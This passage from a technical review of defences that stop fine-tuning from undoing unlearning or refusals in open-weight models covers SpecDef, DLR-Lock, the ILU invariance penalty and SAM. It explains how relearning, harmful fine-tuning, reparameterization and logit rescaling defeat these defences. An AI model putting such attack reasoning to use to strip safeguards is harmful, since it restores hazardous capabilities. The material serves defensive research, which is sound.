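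*Spectral deformation*, or SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a number $\alpha$ and inserts a layer beside each matrix to cancel the change. With single weights, this is like replacing an output of $x$ with $c\,w\,x$, where $w=\alpha$ and $c=1/\alpha$. The output is still $x$, but if $\alpha$ is 1,000, raising $c$ by only 0.001 doubles it. The procedure needs no training and took under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, no score moved by more than about one point, even when $\alpha$ was a billion.

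### What the speed theorems leave open

The theory behind SpecDef uses classical results on the speed of optimization. Let $L$ be the largest curvature of the loss and $R$ the distance from the starting weights to a solution. For a smooth loss, plain gradient descent is guaranteed to reach a point where the gradient's norm is at most $\epsilon$ within about $(LR/\epsilon)^2$ steps. For a smooth convex loss, Nesterov's accelerated method is guaranteed to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss in about $\sqrt{2LR^2/\epsilon}$ steps. Increasing $L$ a hundredfold multiplies the first bound by 10,000 and the second by 10.

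These step counts are enough for any loss in the class, but a certificate requires a step count too small for any attack to succeed. In the two-weight example, an attacker who starts with $v=0$ can use a learning rate of $1/L$ and finish in one step, however large $L$ is. So high curvature can slow an attack, but these results don't prove that it slows every attack.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* raises a similar objection to defences that increase the *condition number*, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The harmful loss can still fall quickly if its gradient is large near the released weights. The paper's method, BECON, is therefore also designed to surround those weights with a region where the harmful loss is nearly flat.

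### Results on two language models

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to five randomly chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B, changing the 25 largest singular values in each. They then tried two attacks. One tried to restore unlearned biology knowledge, and the other tried to make the model harmful using BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They ran each attack three times at each of five learning rates. An attack counted as successful if it reached a score of 60%. A run counted as diverged if the model's *perplexity*, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. The table shows the average final score at two of the learning rates and whether runs diverged.

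| Attack and learning rate | Undefended | $\alpha$ = 1,000 | $\alpha$ = 10,000 | $\alpha$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning, $10^{-6}$ | 62% | 42%, some diverged | 20%, all diverged | 22%, all diverged |
| Relearning, $10^{-5}$ | 66% | 24%, all diverged | 22%, all diverged | 20%, all diverged |
| Harmful fine-tuning, $10^{-6}$ | 62% | 67%, some diverged | 62%, some diverged | 4%, all diverged |
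| Harmful fine-tuning, $10^{-5}$ | 65% | 62%, some diverged | 27%, some diverged | 3%, all diverged |

Relearning failed in every run at every learning rate once $\alpha$ reached 2,500. Harmful fine-tuning was harder to stop, and only the multiplier of one million made every run diverge. When Rosati and colleagues varied the learning rate, ordinary fine-tuning overcame all ten earlier defences they tested against relearning.

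A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate and $\alpha=1{,}000$, harmful fine-tuning on Llama ended after an average of 33 steps, compared with 293 for the undefended model, with a higher average score. GPT-OSS-20B behaved the same way under LoRA. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the undefended model took 580 steps to reach the target, while the version with $\alpha=1{,}000$ took 16, with an average score of 67%. These step counts include runs that diverged as well as successful ones, so they exaggerate the speed-up by an unknown amount. Rosati and colleagues expected some acceleration, because SpecDef enlarges the gradients as well as the curvature. At $\alpha=10{,}000$, all runs on the larger model diverged at all three learning rates tested.

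They also tried three optimizers designed to cope with uneven curvature. Muon was the most effective. When $\alpha$ was 1,000, Muon at its highest learning rate still restored the knowledge in the Llama model in 140 steps, compared with 316 with no defence. All its runs diverged at $\alpha=100{,}000$.

The experiments support the claim that, with a large enough multiplier, standard training breaks the model before it restores the behaviour. This claim is narrower than the word "provable" suggests. The multiplier needed depends on the attack, and the developer has to find it by testing.

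### An informed attacker pays a limited price

The same paper proves that this protection has a limit. Its first step is to show that, if the input data are bounded and the nonlinear parts of the network don't amplify their inputs much, the only way to raise curvature without limit while preserving the outputs is to change the weight matrices. The second step bounds the cost of reversing the effect. Let $M$ be the largest singular value in a network of $n$ layers. There is an equivalent network whose largest singular value is at most

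$$M^{1/k},\qquad\text{with at most } (k-1)\,n \text{ extra layers.}$$

When $M$ is a million and $k=3$, the largest value falls to a hundred and the network has about three times as many layers as it started with. If the developer raises $M$ to a trillion, the attacker needs six times as many layers as the original to bring the largest value back to a hundred. Making the defence a million times stronger by this measure therefore only doubles the size of the attacker's network.

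Experiments on a small model fit this pattern. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to nearly all layers of a language model with 360 million weights. They then restored fast harmful fine-tuning by making the defended model about four times larger when $\alpha$ was 100,000, six times larger when it was a million, and ten times larger when it was ten million. An average training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The layers inserted by the defence had already increased the model to 876 million weights, and every user has to run those layers.

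The theorem sets an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs, but doesn't rule out an easier attack. Rosati and colleagues think a much easier general attack is unlikely, though they say that SpecDef itself is not secure and don't try to hide its changes to the weights. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that the known ways to change weights without changing outputs follow simple patterns, which an informed attacker can detect and reverse with negligible effort. For SpecDef as published, Sakamoto and colleagues' lower estimate of the effort required seems more realistic.

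A developer could try to find a better-hidden change through training. Sakamoto and colleagues tested a simple version of this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They trained it to keep its outputs while increasing either the curvature or the weights' distance from their starting values, using 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. No run achieved a large increase without altering the outputs, although a simple rescaling can do so while leaving them exactly the same. The developer has to use gradient descent to find weights on which gradient descent works badly, and gradient descent may be no better at this than at the attacker's task.

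Rosati and colleagues conclude that curvature control offers safety when nobody is trying to defeat it, but little security against a capable attacker. Even the safety benefit is limited, because SpecDef slows training on all data. A user who fine-tunes the defended model on school mathematics can't accidentally remove its refusals, but probably can't teach it any mathematics either. Of the four conditions for an immunized model, SpecDef meets the stability condition but not the trainability condition.

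### Why removing the information is not enough

Unlearning and data filtering target only dangerous knowledge, so they don't have to slow down other training. But Rosati and colleagues prove in their October paper that a model with no trace of that knowledge doesn't necessarily need a long time to acquire it.

They measure what remains by *mutual information*, which is zero when knowing one quantity is of no help in predicting another. In their example, the input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the target $Y$ is equal to $X$. The model outputs $aX$, and the developer releases it with $a=0$. Its output is then always zero, so nobody can use that output to guess $Y$ better than by tossing a coin. Since $X^2=1$, the squared-error loss is

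$$\tfrac12(aX-Y)^2=\tfrac12(a-1)^2,$$

and its slope at $a=0$ is $-1$. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model is perfect.

Any certificate that depends only on this information must therefore give a bound of at most one step when the information is zero, provided the class includes this model and this attack. The same example applies to data filtering. If the developer trains the rest of the model on safe data only and never touches $a$, the weights contain no information about the harmful examples, but recovery still takes one step because the model receives an input that makes the missing answer easy to learn. A language model that has lost facts about dangerous viruses may likewise relearn them easily if it retains knowledge of ordinary biology.

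The amount of information doesn't determine recovery time in the other direction either. A model that outputs $abX$ gives zero for both $(a,b)=(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Gradient descent can reach a perfect model in one step from $(0,1)$, but it never moves from $(0,0)$ because both slopes are zero there. Checking only the outputs therefore can't show which pair an unlearning method has produced.

Another of their constructions shows the effect of training order. The model has a single weight, which starts at zero and is its prediction for every input. It trains at a learning rate of 0.5 on nine safe examples with label 0 and one harmful example with a random label of $+1$ or $-1$. The attacker later fine-tunes it on the harmful example at a learning rate of 0.1 until the loss is 0.01 or less. Working out their formulas for this case gives the following results.

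| Harmful example | Information kept about its label | Size of the weight | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last in training | 1 bit | 0.5 | 12 steps |
| First in training | 1 bit | 0.001 | 19 steps |
| Filtered out | None | 0 | 19 steps |

The first two models both retain the label exactly, in the sign of the weight, yet one takes more than 1.5 times as long to recover as the other. The second and third recover equally slowly, although what they retain is completely different. In tests on a small language model with 160 million weights, Rosati and colleagues also found that recovery tended to be faster when the target data came later in training.

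### The fastest equivalent model

Reparameterizing a model leaves its outputs, and so the information in them, unchanged, but it can make training much faster or slower. For example, if a model uses two weights only through their product, doubling one and halving the other doesn't change its predictions. The gradient with respect to the doubled weight is half as large, so a gradient step moves that weight half as far, or a quarter as far relative to its new size. The halved weight moves twice as far, or four times as far relative to its new size.

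If a developer's certificate depends only on quantities that reparameterization can't change, it must assign the same number of steps to every equivalent version of the model. That bound must be true for all of them, so it can't exceed the recovery time of the version that recovers fastest.

Models with identical outputs can differ greatly in how quickly they relearn a removed ability. Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to 91.7% accuracy on a two-way task, then scrubbed the ability until accuracy fell to 53.4%, close to chance. Relearning the task took 252 steps on average, while a model that had never learned it needed 75. But in one of the three runs, a change that left all the scrubbed model's outputs the same cut recovery from 280 steps to 25, so a lower bound based only on those outputs could be no higher than 25 steps. A similar change erased most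 of the measured advantage of a model trained on filtered data.

A certificate could still be useful if every equivalent version of the model were slow to fine-tune. It could also give each version its own bound based on curvature, which differs between versions. But if attackers can easily switch to another version before training, a certificate that covers them has to use the fastest version they can reach. High curvature at release therefore proves little about an attacker who changes the weights first.

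### What a proof would need

Rosati and colleagues conclude that a certificate has to limit the progress an attacker can make at every point along every permitted path. A basic version for plain gradient descent is easy to derive. If the learning rate is at most $\eta$ and the harmful loss never has a gradient longer than $G$ in the region the attacker can reach, each step lowers the loss by at most $\eta G^2$. Starting from a loss of $\ell_0$, recovery takes at least

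$$T\ \ge\ \frac{\ell_0-\epsilon}{\eta\,G^2}$$

steps. If the loss has to fall by 2, the learning rate is at most 0.00001 and $G$ is 10, this guarantees 2,000 steps.

The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. A higher learning rate shortens it, as it did for the bound on weight distance. The limit $G$ also has to hold throughout the region, for any harmful dataset in the class, so measuring it at the released weights isn't enough. A plateau keeps $G$ small nearby, but an attacker may cross it. Getting a usable value of $G$ for a language model would require controlling how the model's sensitivity to its weights changes during training. Rosati and colleagues list this among the missing ingredients, together with limits on step size. They also suggest studying attacks whose progress doesn't depend on how the model is parameterized, which would remove one source of false security.

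### Guarantees aimed at one kind of data

Because SpecDef blocks all training, the February paper proposed tying high curvature to particular data. In July 2026 Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues published *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*. A distribution-specific method targets one kind of data, and a finite-sample guarantee holds for a limited number of examples, not only as the amount of data goes to infinity. Both would help a developer who has a small collection of harmful texts and wants users to be able to train on everything else.

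The October paper by Rosati and colleagues groups this work with SpecDef, describing both as changes to curvature that preserve the outputs and have convergence guarantees "under specified attack assumptions". Such a guarantee covers only attacks that meet those assumptions, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who reparameterizes the model first unless the assumptions allow for that. If the method works by making singular values very large, the February theorem on what it takes to undo such changes should also apply to it.

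Slowing training on harmful data alone also requires that harmless data overlap very little with it in the model's features. Suppose that a model is linear in its features, that all harmful examples point in one direction, and that the developer makes curvature in that direction a million times larger. A harmless example with only 1% of its length in that direction then has a curvature of about $0.01^2\times10^6$, or 100, in addition to its original curvature of 1. The largest stable learning rate for harmless training falls about a hundredfold. With an overlap of 0.1%, it would fall only by half. Virology papers and texts on dangerous viruses surely overlap by more than that, so a defence strong enough to slow training on the dangerous texts would probably also slow training on the virology papers.

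### Making each step more expensive

Another kind of bound concerns the computing resources each training step needs instead of the number of steps. When a network only answers questions, it can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them. During training, it has to keep them to calculate the gradient. Sakamoto and colleagues use this difference in DLR-Lock, which replaces certain blocks of the model with much deeper stacks of thin layers. The stacks have about the same total number of weights as the original blocks and are trained to imitate them. Training the modified model needs far more memory, but running it takes about the same resources as before if the developer provides specially written code.

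For ordinary fine-tuning, they prove that the cost multiplier $\kappa$ is at least proportional to $d/r$, where $d$ is the width of the model's internal representation and $r$ is the width of the thin layers. With $d=4{,}096$ and $r=64$, the ratio is 64, but the constant of proportionality is unspecified. The proof assumes that the defended model needs as many training tokens as the original, that processing speed is proportional to the number of examples that fit in memory, and that the replaced blocks account for most of the memory use.

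It also assumes that the attacker stores every intermediate result and doesn't try to get around the defence. The evidence about attackers who do try is experimental. Sakamoto and colleagues tested several attacks with full knowledge of the method, including LoRA and attempts to convert the new blocks back into ordinary ones, and none made adaptation easy again. The bound covers fine-tuning for any purpose, so a hospital adapting the model to its records would face the same multiplier as an attacker. Attackers may also need to defeat the defence only once, because anyone who recovers an ordinary version of the model can share it for others to fine-tune without the multiplier.

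## Experiments that add an invariance penalty to unlearning

The defences partly supported by proofs slow down all training, harmless or not. Wang and colleagues wanted a model that could learn harmless tasks at normal speed without regaining the knowledge its developer had removed. Their method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), has no theorem about fine-tuning, so the evidence for it is experimental.

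### How a fine-tuning dataset becomes an environment

ILU adds one term to an ordinary unlearning objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \ell_u(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\nabla_{w}\,\ell_i(w\circ\theta;\,\mathcal D_i)\big|_{w=1}\Big)^2.$$

Here $\ell_u$ is the sum of forget and retain losses from NPO or RMU, $\mathcal D_i$ is a fine-tuning dataset, and $\ell_i$ is the ordinary training loss on it. The second term is the IRMv1 penalty. Wang and colleagues call each fine-tuning dataset an environment because it is a condition under which the forgetting should hold. They hope that if the model's loss on such a dataset is already stationary, later fine-tuning will change the weights very little.

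IRM uses the same datasets in both terms of its objective, whereas ILU uses the material to be forgotten only in the first term and the fine-tuning data only in the second, which is the penalty. The ILU penalty therefore never measures whether the model has forgotten anything.

The default version uses a single environment, the school mathematics dataset GSM8K, and computes the penalty on 48 of its problems at each unlearning step. Another version uses 16 examples each from GSM8K, AGNews (sorting news articles by topic) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). Wang and colleagues also tried the forget set as the environment, but this gave less protection than GSM8K. They point to a conflict between the unlearning term and the penalty, because making the loss on the forgotten texts stationary may require predicting those texts better.

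### Results on hazardous biology

Wang and colleagues removed biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, using biology articles as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model separately on each of six tasks until its accuracy levelled off. The tasks were the three above plus SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive), MNLI (judging whether one sentence implies another) and QQP (spotting duplicate questions).

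They measured forget quality a quarter of the way through fine-tuning, halfway through and at the end, then averaged the three values. A model that went from 0.68 to 0.67 to 0.60 would score 0.65. The table averages these scores over the six tasks. Chance-level accuracy on WMDP corresponds to a forget quality of 0.75.

| Method | Forget quality before fine-tuning | Average during fine-tuning | Accuracy on the new tasks |
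|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.36 | 0.37 | 82.5% |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 82.4% |
| RMU with ILU, one dataset | 0.68 | 0.65 | 82.3% |
| RMU with ILU, three datasets | 0.67 | 0.64 | 81.9% |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 80.3% |
| NPO with ILU, one dataset | 0.56 | 0.56 | 81.2% |
| NPO with ILU, three datasets | 0.53 | 0.52 | 81.0% |

RMU alone lost about four fifths of its improvement over the original model, while RMU with ILU lost about a tenth. The tables give no error bars, but the gap of 0.23 is far too large to be sampling error on a test with more than a thousand questions. ILU helped NPO less, raising its average by 0.09, and the version with ILU was already 0.04 ahead before any fine-tuning.

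Task accuracy hardly changed, so ILU didn't achieve this by making the model hard to train. On these six tasks, it therefore nearly meets the trainability condition, which SpecDef fails.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues compared ILU with two other methods designed to make unlearning last. NPO with ILU averaged 0.70 during fine-tuning, against 0.61 for NPO alone. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activations during unlearning, reached 0.64. TAR, a defence trained against simulated fine-tuning attacks, matched ILU at 0.70 but took 7,442 minutes to train, or just over five days, compared with 118 minutes for ILU. ILU still took nearly eight times as long as NPO alone, which took 15 minutes.

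In its Llama results, the paper lists the original model's accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K after fine-tuning as 0.75, in a column of percentages. This probably means 75%, in which case all four unlearned models did much worse, at 55% to 57%. Plain NPO is one of the four, so ILU would not be the cause, but adaptability would have fallen more than the averages show.

The method also needs careful tuning of $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.05$, the penalty did little to protect forgetting, while values above 0.1 could weaken the forgetting itself. A developer has to choose $\lambda$ before knowing which tasks users will train on.

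### Results on books and news

MUSE, a second benchmark, tests whether a model has forgotten the Harry Potter books or a collection of BBC news articles. One score measures how closely the model reproduces the text word for word, and another how well it answers questions about it. Lower scores mean better forgetting. The table shows four of the results, each before and after fine-tuning.

| Material and measure | Fine-tuning task | Before unlearning | NPO | NPO with ILU |
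|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, word for word | WinoGrande | 58.4 | 2.5 → 57.3 | 0 → 0 |
| News, content | WinoGrande | 63.9 | 40.8 → 65.0 | 47.0 → 48.7 |
| Books, content | AGNews | 59.4 | 0 → 36.4 | 0 → 14.4 |
| Books, content | GSM8K | 59.4 | 0 → 38.0 | 0 → 31.5 |

ILU's clearest success is in the first row. Fine-tuning almost completely reversed NPO's forgetting of the exact wording but left ILU's intact. But ILU learned the new task less well, scoring 59.0% on WinoGrande against NPO's 67.4%, where guessing gives 50%. This may explain part of the difference in forgetting.

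In the last row, more than half of the removed content came back after fine-tuning on GSM8K, the dataset used in the penalty. Fine-tuning the ILU model on any of the other five tasks brought back less. If the penalty worked by making the model stationary on its training environment, GSM8K should have brought back the least.

Sample outputs show another limitation. Wang and colleagues prompted their fine-tuned models with the openings of texts on herpes epidemiology and mRNA vaccines, both ordinary medical subjects. The NPO model continued with coherent biology, while the ILU models printed strings of symbols or repeated words such as "raw" and "text". The researchers count the first result as a failure and the second as a success. The ILU models' unlearning survived fine-tuning, but a hospital could not use such a model to summarize a vaccine study without first repairing it, and the researchers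 don't test whether the repair would also restore the dangerous knowledge.

### What the penalty measures

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Let $z$ be the list of logits, $p$ the probabilities, and $y$ a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. If $w$ multiplies the logits, the derivative of the usual loss at $w=1$ is the average of $(p-y)^{\top}z$. The ILU penalty for one dataset is therefore

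$$\Big(\mathbb E\big[(p-y)^{\top}z\big]\Big)^2.$$

Raising $w$ makes every prediction more confident, and lowering it makes them less confident. The penalty is zero when neither change would reduce the average loss, which means the model's overall confidence is well scaled. A model can meet this condition and still predict poorly.

Suppose a model choosing between answers A and B gives A a probability of 75% on each of four questions. A is correct for three of them. The logits can be $\ln 3\approx1.10$ for A and 0 for B, so $(p-y)^{\top}z$ is $-0.27$ for each of the three questions and $+0.82$ for the fourth. The four values add up to zero, so the penalty is zero.

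Suppose we add a feature to the model that equals 1 on the fourth question and 0 on the others, with a trainable weight that adds to the logit for A. The slope of the average loss with respect to this weight is $0.75/4$, or about 0.19, so gradient descent lowers the weight. Training this weight alone can cut the average loss from 0.56 to nearly 0.22. The penalty was zero throughout the first step of this training, and it did not limit how the change might affect other behaviour that relies on the same weight.

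In a real network, the logits are usually $z=Wh$, where $W$ is the output layer and $h$ the activations that feed it. The derivative with respect to $w$ then equals

$$\sum_{j,k}W_{jk}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{jk}}.$$

This is a single weighted sum of the gradients in the output layer. Zephyr-7B has about 131 million weights in that layer and about seven billion in total. The penalty can be zero even when almost all of these weights have nonzero gradients.

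What a defender needs to control is the effect of training on the forget loss. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on a dataset $\mathcal D$ changes the forget loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\ell_f\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell_{\mathcal D}.$$

The developer could keep this small by shrinking the gradient on the new data, shrinking the gradient of the forget loss, or making the two gradients perpendicular. The formula for ILU does none of these directly. The experiments also show that ILU didn't make the model fully stationary on GSM8K. A model with no gradient there couldn't have started to learn from it, but the ILU models learned mathematics about as well as the others.

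The implementation may differ from the published formula. According to the README of the official repository, OPTML-Group's *Unlearn-ILU*, the code is still in progress. If the code penalized the gradient with respect to all the weights, the condition would be much stronger, and the objections about confidence would not apply. The evidence from successful fine-tuning would still show that the gradient had not vanished.

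Even as written, the penalty could help indirectly. Its gradient reaches every layer, so it changes how unlearning proceeds. It might act as a weak retain loss that protects the model's mathematical ability while NPO or RMU disrupts its knowledge of biology. Later training would then have less damage to repair and might move the weights less. Wang and colleagues could test this by removing the penalty and adding the same GSM8K examples to the ordinary retain loss. If forgetting lasted just as long, invariance would not explain its durability.

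### Training tasks and unseen tasks

Wang and colleagues stress that ILU protects against fine-tuning on tasks that its penalty did not include. The detailed results show that it protected against those tasks about as well as against the tasks the penalty did include.

| Model and method | Average for tasks in the penalty | Average for other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, RMU with ILU, one dataset | 0.64 | 0.65 |
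| Zephyr, RMU with ILU, three datasets | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Zephyr, NPO with ILU, one dataset | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Zephyr, NPO with ILU, three datasets | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Llama, NPO with ILU, one dataset | 0.70 | 0.70 |

This result is good for developers, who can't list every future task, but it fits poorly with the invariance account. Adding two more environments brought no benefit, although IRM relies on differences between environments and should have improved. With NPO, the addition also lowered the MMLU score from 55.5% to 51.7%.

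Wang and colleagues suggest that three datasets make the optimization harder because unlearning has to agree with several fine-tuning directions at once. The smaller batches could also be responsible. Squaring the average of $n$ noisy values adds a noise term proportional to $1/n$. If the program squares each dataset's average separately, three batches of 16 add nine times as much noise as one batch of 48, assuming the datasets are equally variable and $\lambda$ is the same. So we can't tell from this comparison whether more datasets would help under equal conditions.

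If fine-tuning tasks mostly move the weights along shared directions, one task can represent many. This would explain why protection is similar across tasks without IRM, but not why a penalty that does not measure forgetting should preserve it.

### The task-vector explanation

To explain why ILU lasts, Wang and colleagues compared the directions of three weight changes: the one unlearning makes, the one fine-tuning makes to the original model, and the one fine-tuning makes to the unlearned model. They compared them by cosine, which is 1 when two changes point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite.

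| Directions compared | NPO | NPO with ILU |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning and fine-tuning of the original model | −0.92 | −0.64 |
| Unlearning and later fine-tuning of the unlearned model | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning of the original model and of the unlearned model | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The middle row supports Wang and colleagues' account, because fine-tuning partly reversed the direction that NPO had taken but moved almost at right angles to the direction that ILU had taken. The last row is evidence against it. They treat alignment with ordinary fine-tuning as a sign that the model is drifting back towards its old knowledge, and ILU shows more of this alignment than NPO does.

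The cosines also don't measure the length of the changes. If the fine-tuning change is a tenth as long as the unlearning change, then with a cosine of −0.41 it reverses only about 4% of the movement that NPO made. Whether 4% matters depends on how sensitive the forgotten answers are to that part of the change. A change perpendicular to the unlearning direction can also restore knowledge if the model can retrieve it another way.

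Wang and colleagues treat GSM8K as unrelated to the forget set because the two task vectors are nearly perpendicular. Yet in the first row, unlearning the forget set moved the weights almost exactly opposite to fine-tuning on GSM8K. Both can be true, because unlearning a text need not reverse the change made by training on it. But then a nearly zero cosine between task vectors is a poor test of which future datasets can be trained on without disturbing the unlearning.

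### Flatness as a rival explanation

Wang and colleagues suggest in passing that ILU probably makes the loss smoother around the released weights. Other experiments show that smoothness alone can make unlearning more durable. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

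At each step, SAM finds the small weight change $\delta$ that most undoes the forgetting, computes the forget gradient at the changed weights, and uses it to update the original weights. To first order, this is the same as minimizing $\ell_f+\rho\,\|\nabla_\theta\ell_f\|$.

The extra term is linked to durability because, for a small weight change $\Delta$, the forget loss can change by at most about $\|\nabla_\theta\ell_f\|\,\|\Delta\|$, whatever data caused the change. SAM therefore needs no list of environments. Fan, Jia and colleagues also found that NPO with SAM kept its forget quality better than plain NPO after fine-tuning on AGNews, GSM8K and SST-2. NPO with SAM had not been trained on those datasets, so it gave the kind of general protection that Wang and colleagues attribute to invariance.

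Fan, Jia and colleagues tested four other ways to smooth the loss, using small relearning attacks on Zephyr-7B. The table gives forget quality.

| Method | Before attack | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| With SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| With random weight noise | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
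| With a curvature penalty | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| With a gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| With averaged weights | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

All five variants helped, but mostly by delaying the return of the knowledge. Sixty examples were enough to undo most of the forgetting under each variant.

The choice of optimizer also matters. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used no fine-tuning dataset in training and left the unlearning objective alone, changing only the rule for updating the weights. Less precise optimizers, such as one that keeps only the sign of each component of the update, often produced more durable forgetting. The researchers attribute this to noisy updates, which tend to move the weights into regions where small changes do less harm.

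These results make flatness a plausible cause of ILU's success, but forget scores alone are not enough to confirm it. A direct test would measure the gradient and curvature of the forget loss with and without the ILU penalty, then check whether SAM tuned to the same flatness protects equally well.

Flatness may not be enough either. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), SAM separates forgotten from retained material mainly along the dominant components of the model's representations, and relearning easily reverses that separation. The paper proposes also separating them along minor components, where changes mostly survive the attack. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found that an image classifier's accuracy on forgotten examples could rise from about 50% to nearly 100% after training on retained examples alone. Their approach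 is to regularize the weights themselves.

### Relearning from the forget set

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between ILU and SAM by fine-tuning six unlearned Zephyr models for one pass over 60 examples from the forget set.

| Method | Forget quality before | After relearning | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| RMU with ILU | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| RMU with SAM | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
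| NPO | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| NPO with ILU | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

RMU returned to the original model's 0.36. ILU kept a little over half of the improvement and SAM kept four fifths. Wang and colleagues point out that SAM trains against weight changes that reverse forgetting, so it uses advance information about this sort of attack, whereas ILU used only mathematics problems. That makes ILU's partial success more interesting scientifically. But a developer always has the forget set and has no reason not to use it in the defence.

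The two papers report very different levels of protection from SAM. In both, the attack on Zephyr-7B unlearned with NPO and SAM used 60 examples and one pass. Forget quality fell from 0.56 to 0.54 in one paper and from 0.74 to 0.45 in the other, a larger difference than any between ILU and SAM. The unlearned models were not equivalent, since Fan, Jia and colleagues' NPO model scored 44% on MMLU, while Wang and colleagues chose one that stayed close to the original and scored about 57%. Attack settings such as the learning rate may also have differed. Changing the strength of unlearning could easily change a ranking based on either table.

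### Later tests and untested cases

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) retested ILU as one of twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Several of them also worked on the original ILU paper, so this is not an independent replication. They used two attacks: 100 steps of relearning on the forget set, with four examples per step, and 250 steps of fine-tuning on GSM8K, SST-2 or MNLI, with 32 examples per step. Under both attacks, unlearning with NPO was more durable with the invariance penalty than without it. SAM and TAR also improved durability, so the benefit was again not specific to invariance.

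Multiple-choice scores can miss a model's loss of the ability to write coherent answers. Fan, Wang and colleagues also asked the models to answer WMDP questions in their own words and measured how often the response implied the correct answer. The original model scored 0.70, RMU 0.16, NPO 0.02, and the model with the invariance penalty 0.00. A score of zero doesn't establish that a model has forgotten the material, because a model that produces gibberish also scores zero. One of NPO's answers was the string "@nate" repeated. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, NPO kept 72% on MMLU but answered none of the GSM8K problems correctly. Wang and colleagues checked general ability before fine-tuning with MMLU, which would probably miss such a collapse.

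The Qwen experiment also casts doubt on how widely the headline result applies. Plain RMU's forget quality barely fell there, from 0.68 before fine-tuning to between 0.64 and 0.68 after training on the three unrelated tasks. On Zephyr, similar tasks had wiped out most of RMU's effect. The difference could be due to the model, the length of training or the learning rate. If ordinary unlearning already survives benign fine-tuning, adding an invariance penalty can help only a little. Fan, Wang and colleagues did not run the penalty on Qwen, so the evidence for ILU comes from models with seven or eight billion weights.

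The benign tasks in these studies are also a narrow sample. None teaches biology, so the results don't show whether a virologist could restore ordinary knowledge without the hazardous part. The format of the training data may matter as well as its subject. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) cites work in which forgotten facts about fictional authors returned after training on questions that had the same sentence structure but were about different authors. Training on multiple-choice law exams might therefore disturb forgetting in ways that training on film reviews would not.

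Wang and colleagues stopped fine-tuning when task accuracy levelled off, and they didn't test an attacker who knows about ILU and chooses the data, learning rate and length of training to defeat it. An attacker could also rescale the logits before training. If the output layer is linear, multiplying its weights by a constant changes the penalty without changing the ranking of the answers, so a low penalty at release puts no lasting constraint on the model.

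They leave refusal to future work. One later paper, *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), applies invariance to safety training, but its environments are the contexts in which a request appears. It aims for a model that behaves safely however someone frames a dangerous request. A penalty that only required equal behaviour in every context could be satisfied by making the model less safe. If a model complied with 2% of dangerous requests in one context and 40% in another, raising the first figure to 40% would make the two equal. Even if the method protected a model with fixed weights, fine-tuning could still remove the protection.

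In principle, applying ILU to refusal would only require replacing the unlearning loss with a loss on refusals and keeping the penalty on a harmless dataset. Adding harmful examples to the penalty would probably backfire. ILU gave less protection when its environment was the forget set, and a penalty on compliant answers to dangerous requests would create the same conflict, because the model could make that loss stationary by learning to give those answers.

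## Defences trained against simulated fine-tuning

ILU's penalty uses only harmless datasets and doesn't measure how fine-tuning affects the removed knowledge. The main alternative is to simulate the attacker's fine-tuning during training and look for weights that withstand it. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen such defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and divided them by aim. *Anchoring* defences try to prevent the model from learning harmful behaviour. *Self-destruction* defences let the model learn it but try to make harmful training ruin its general ability, so that the attacker gets a model that complies with harmful requests but is too incompetent to be useful.

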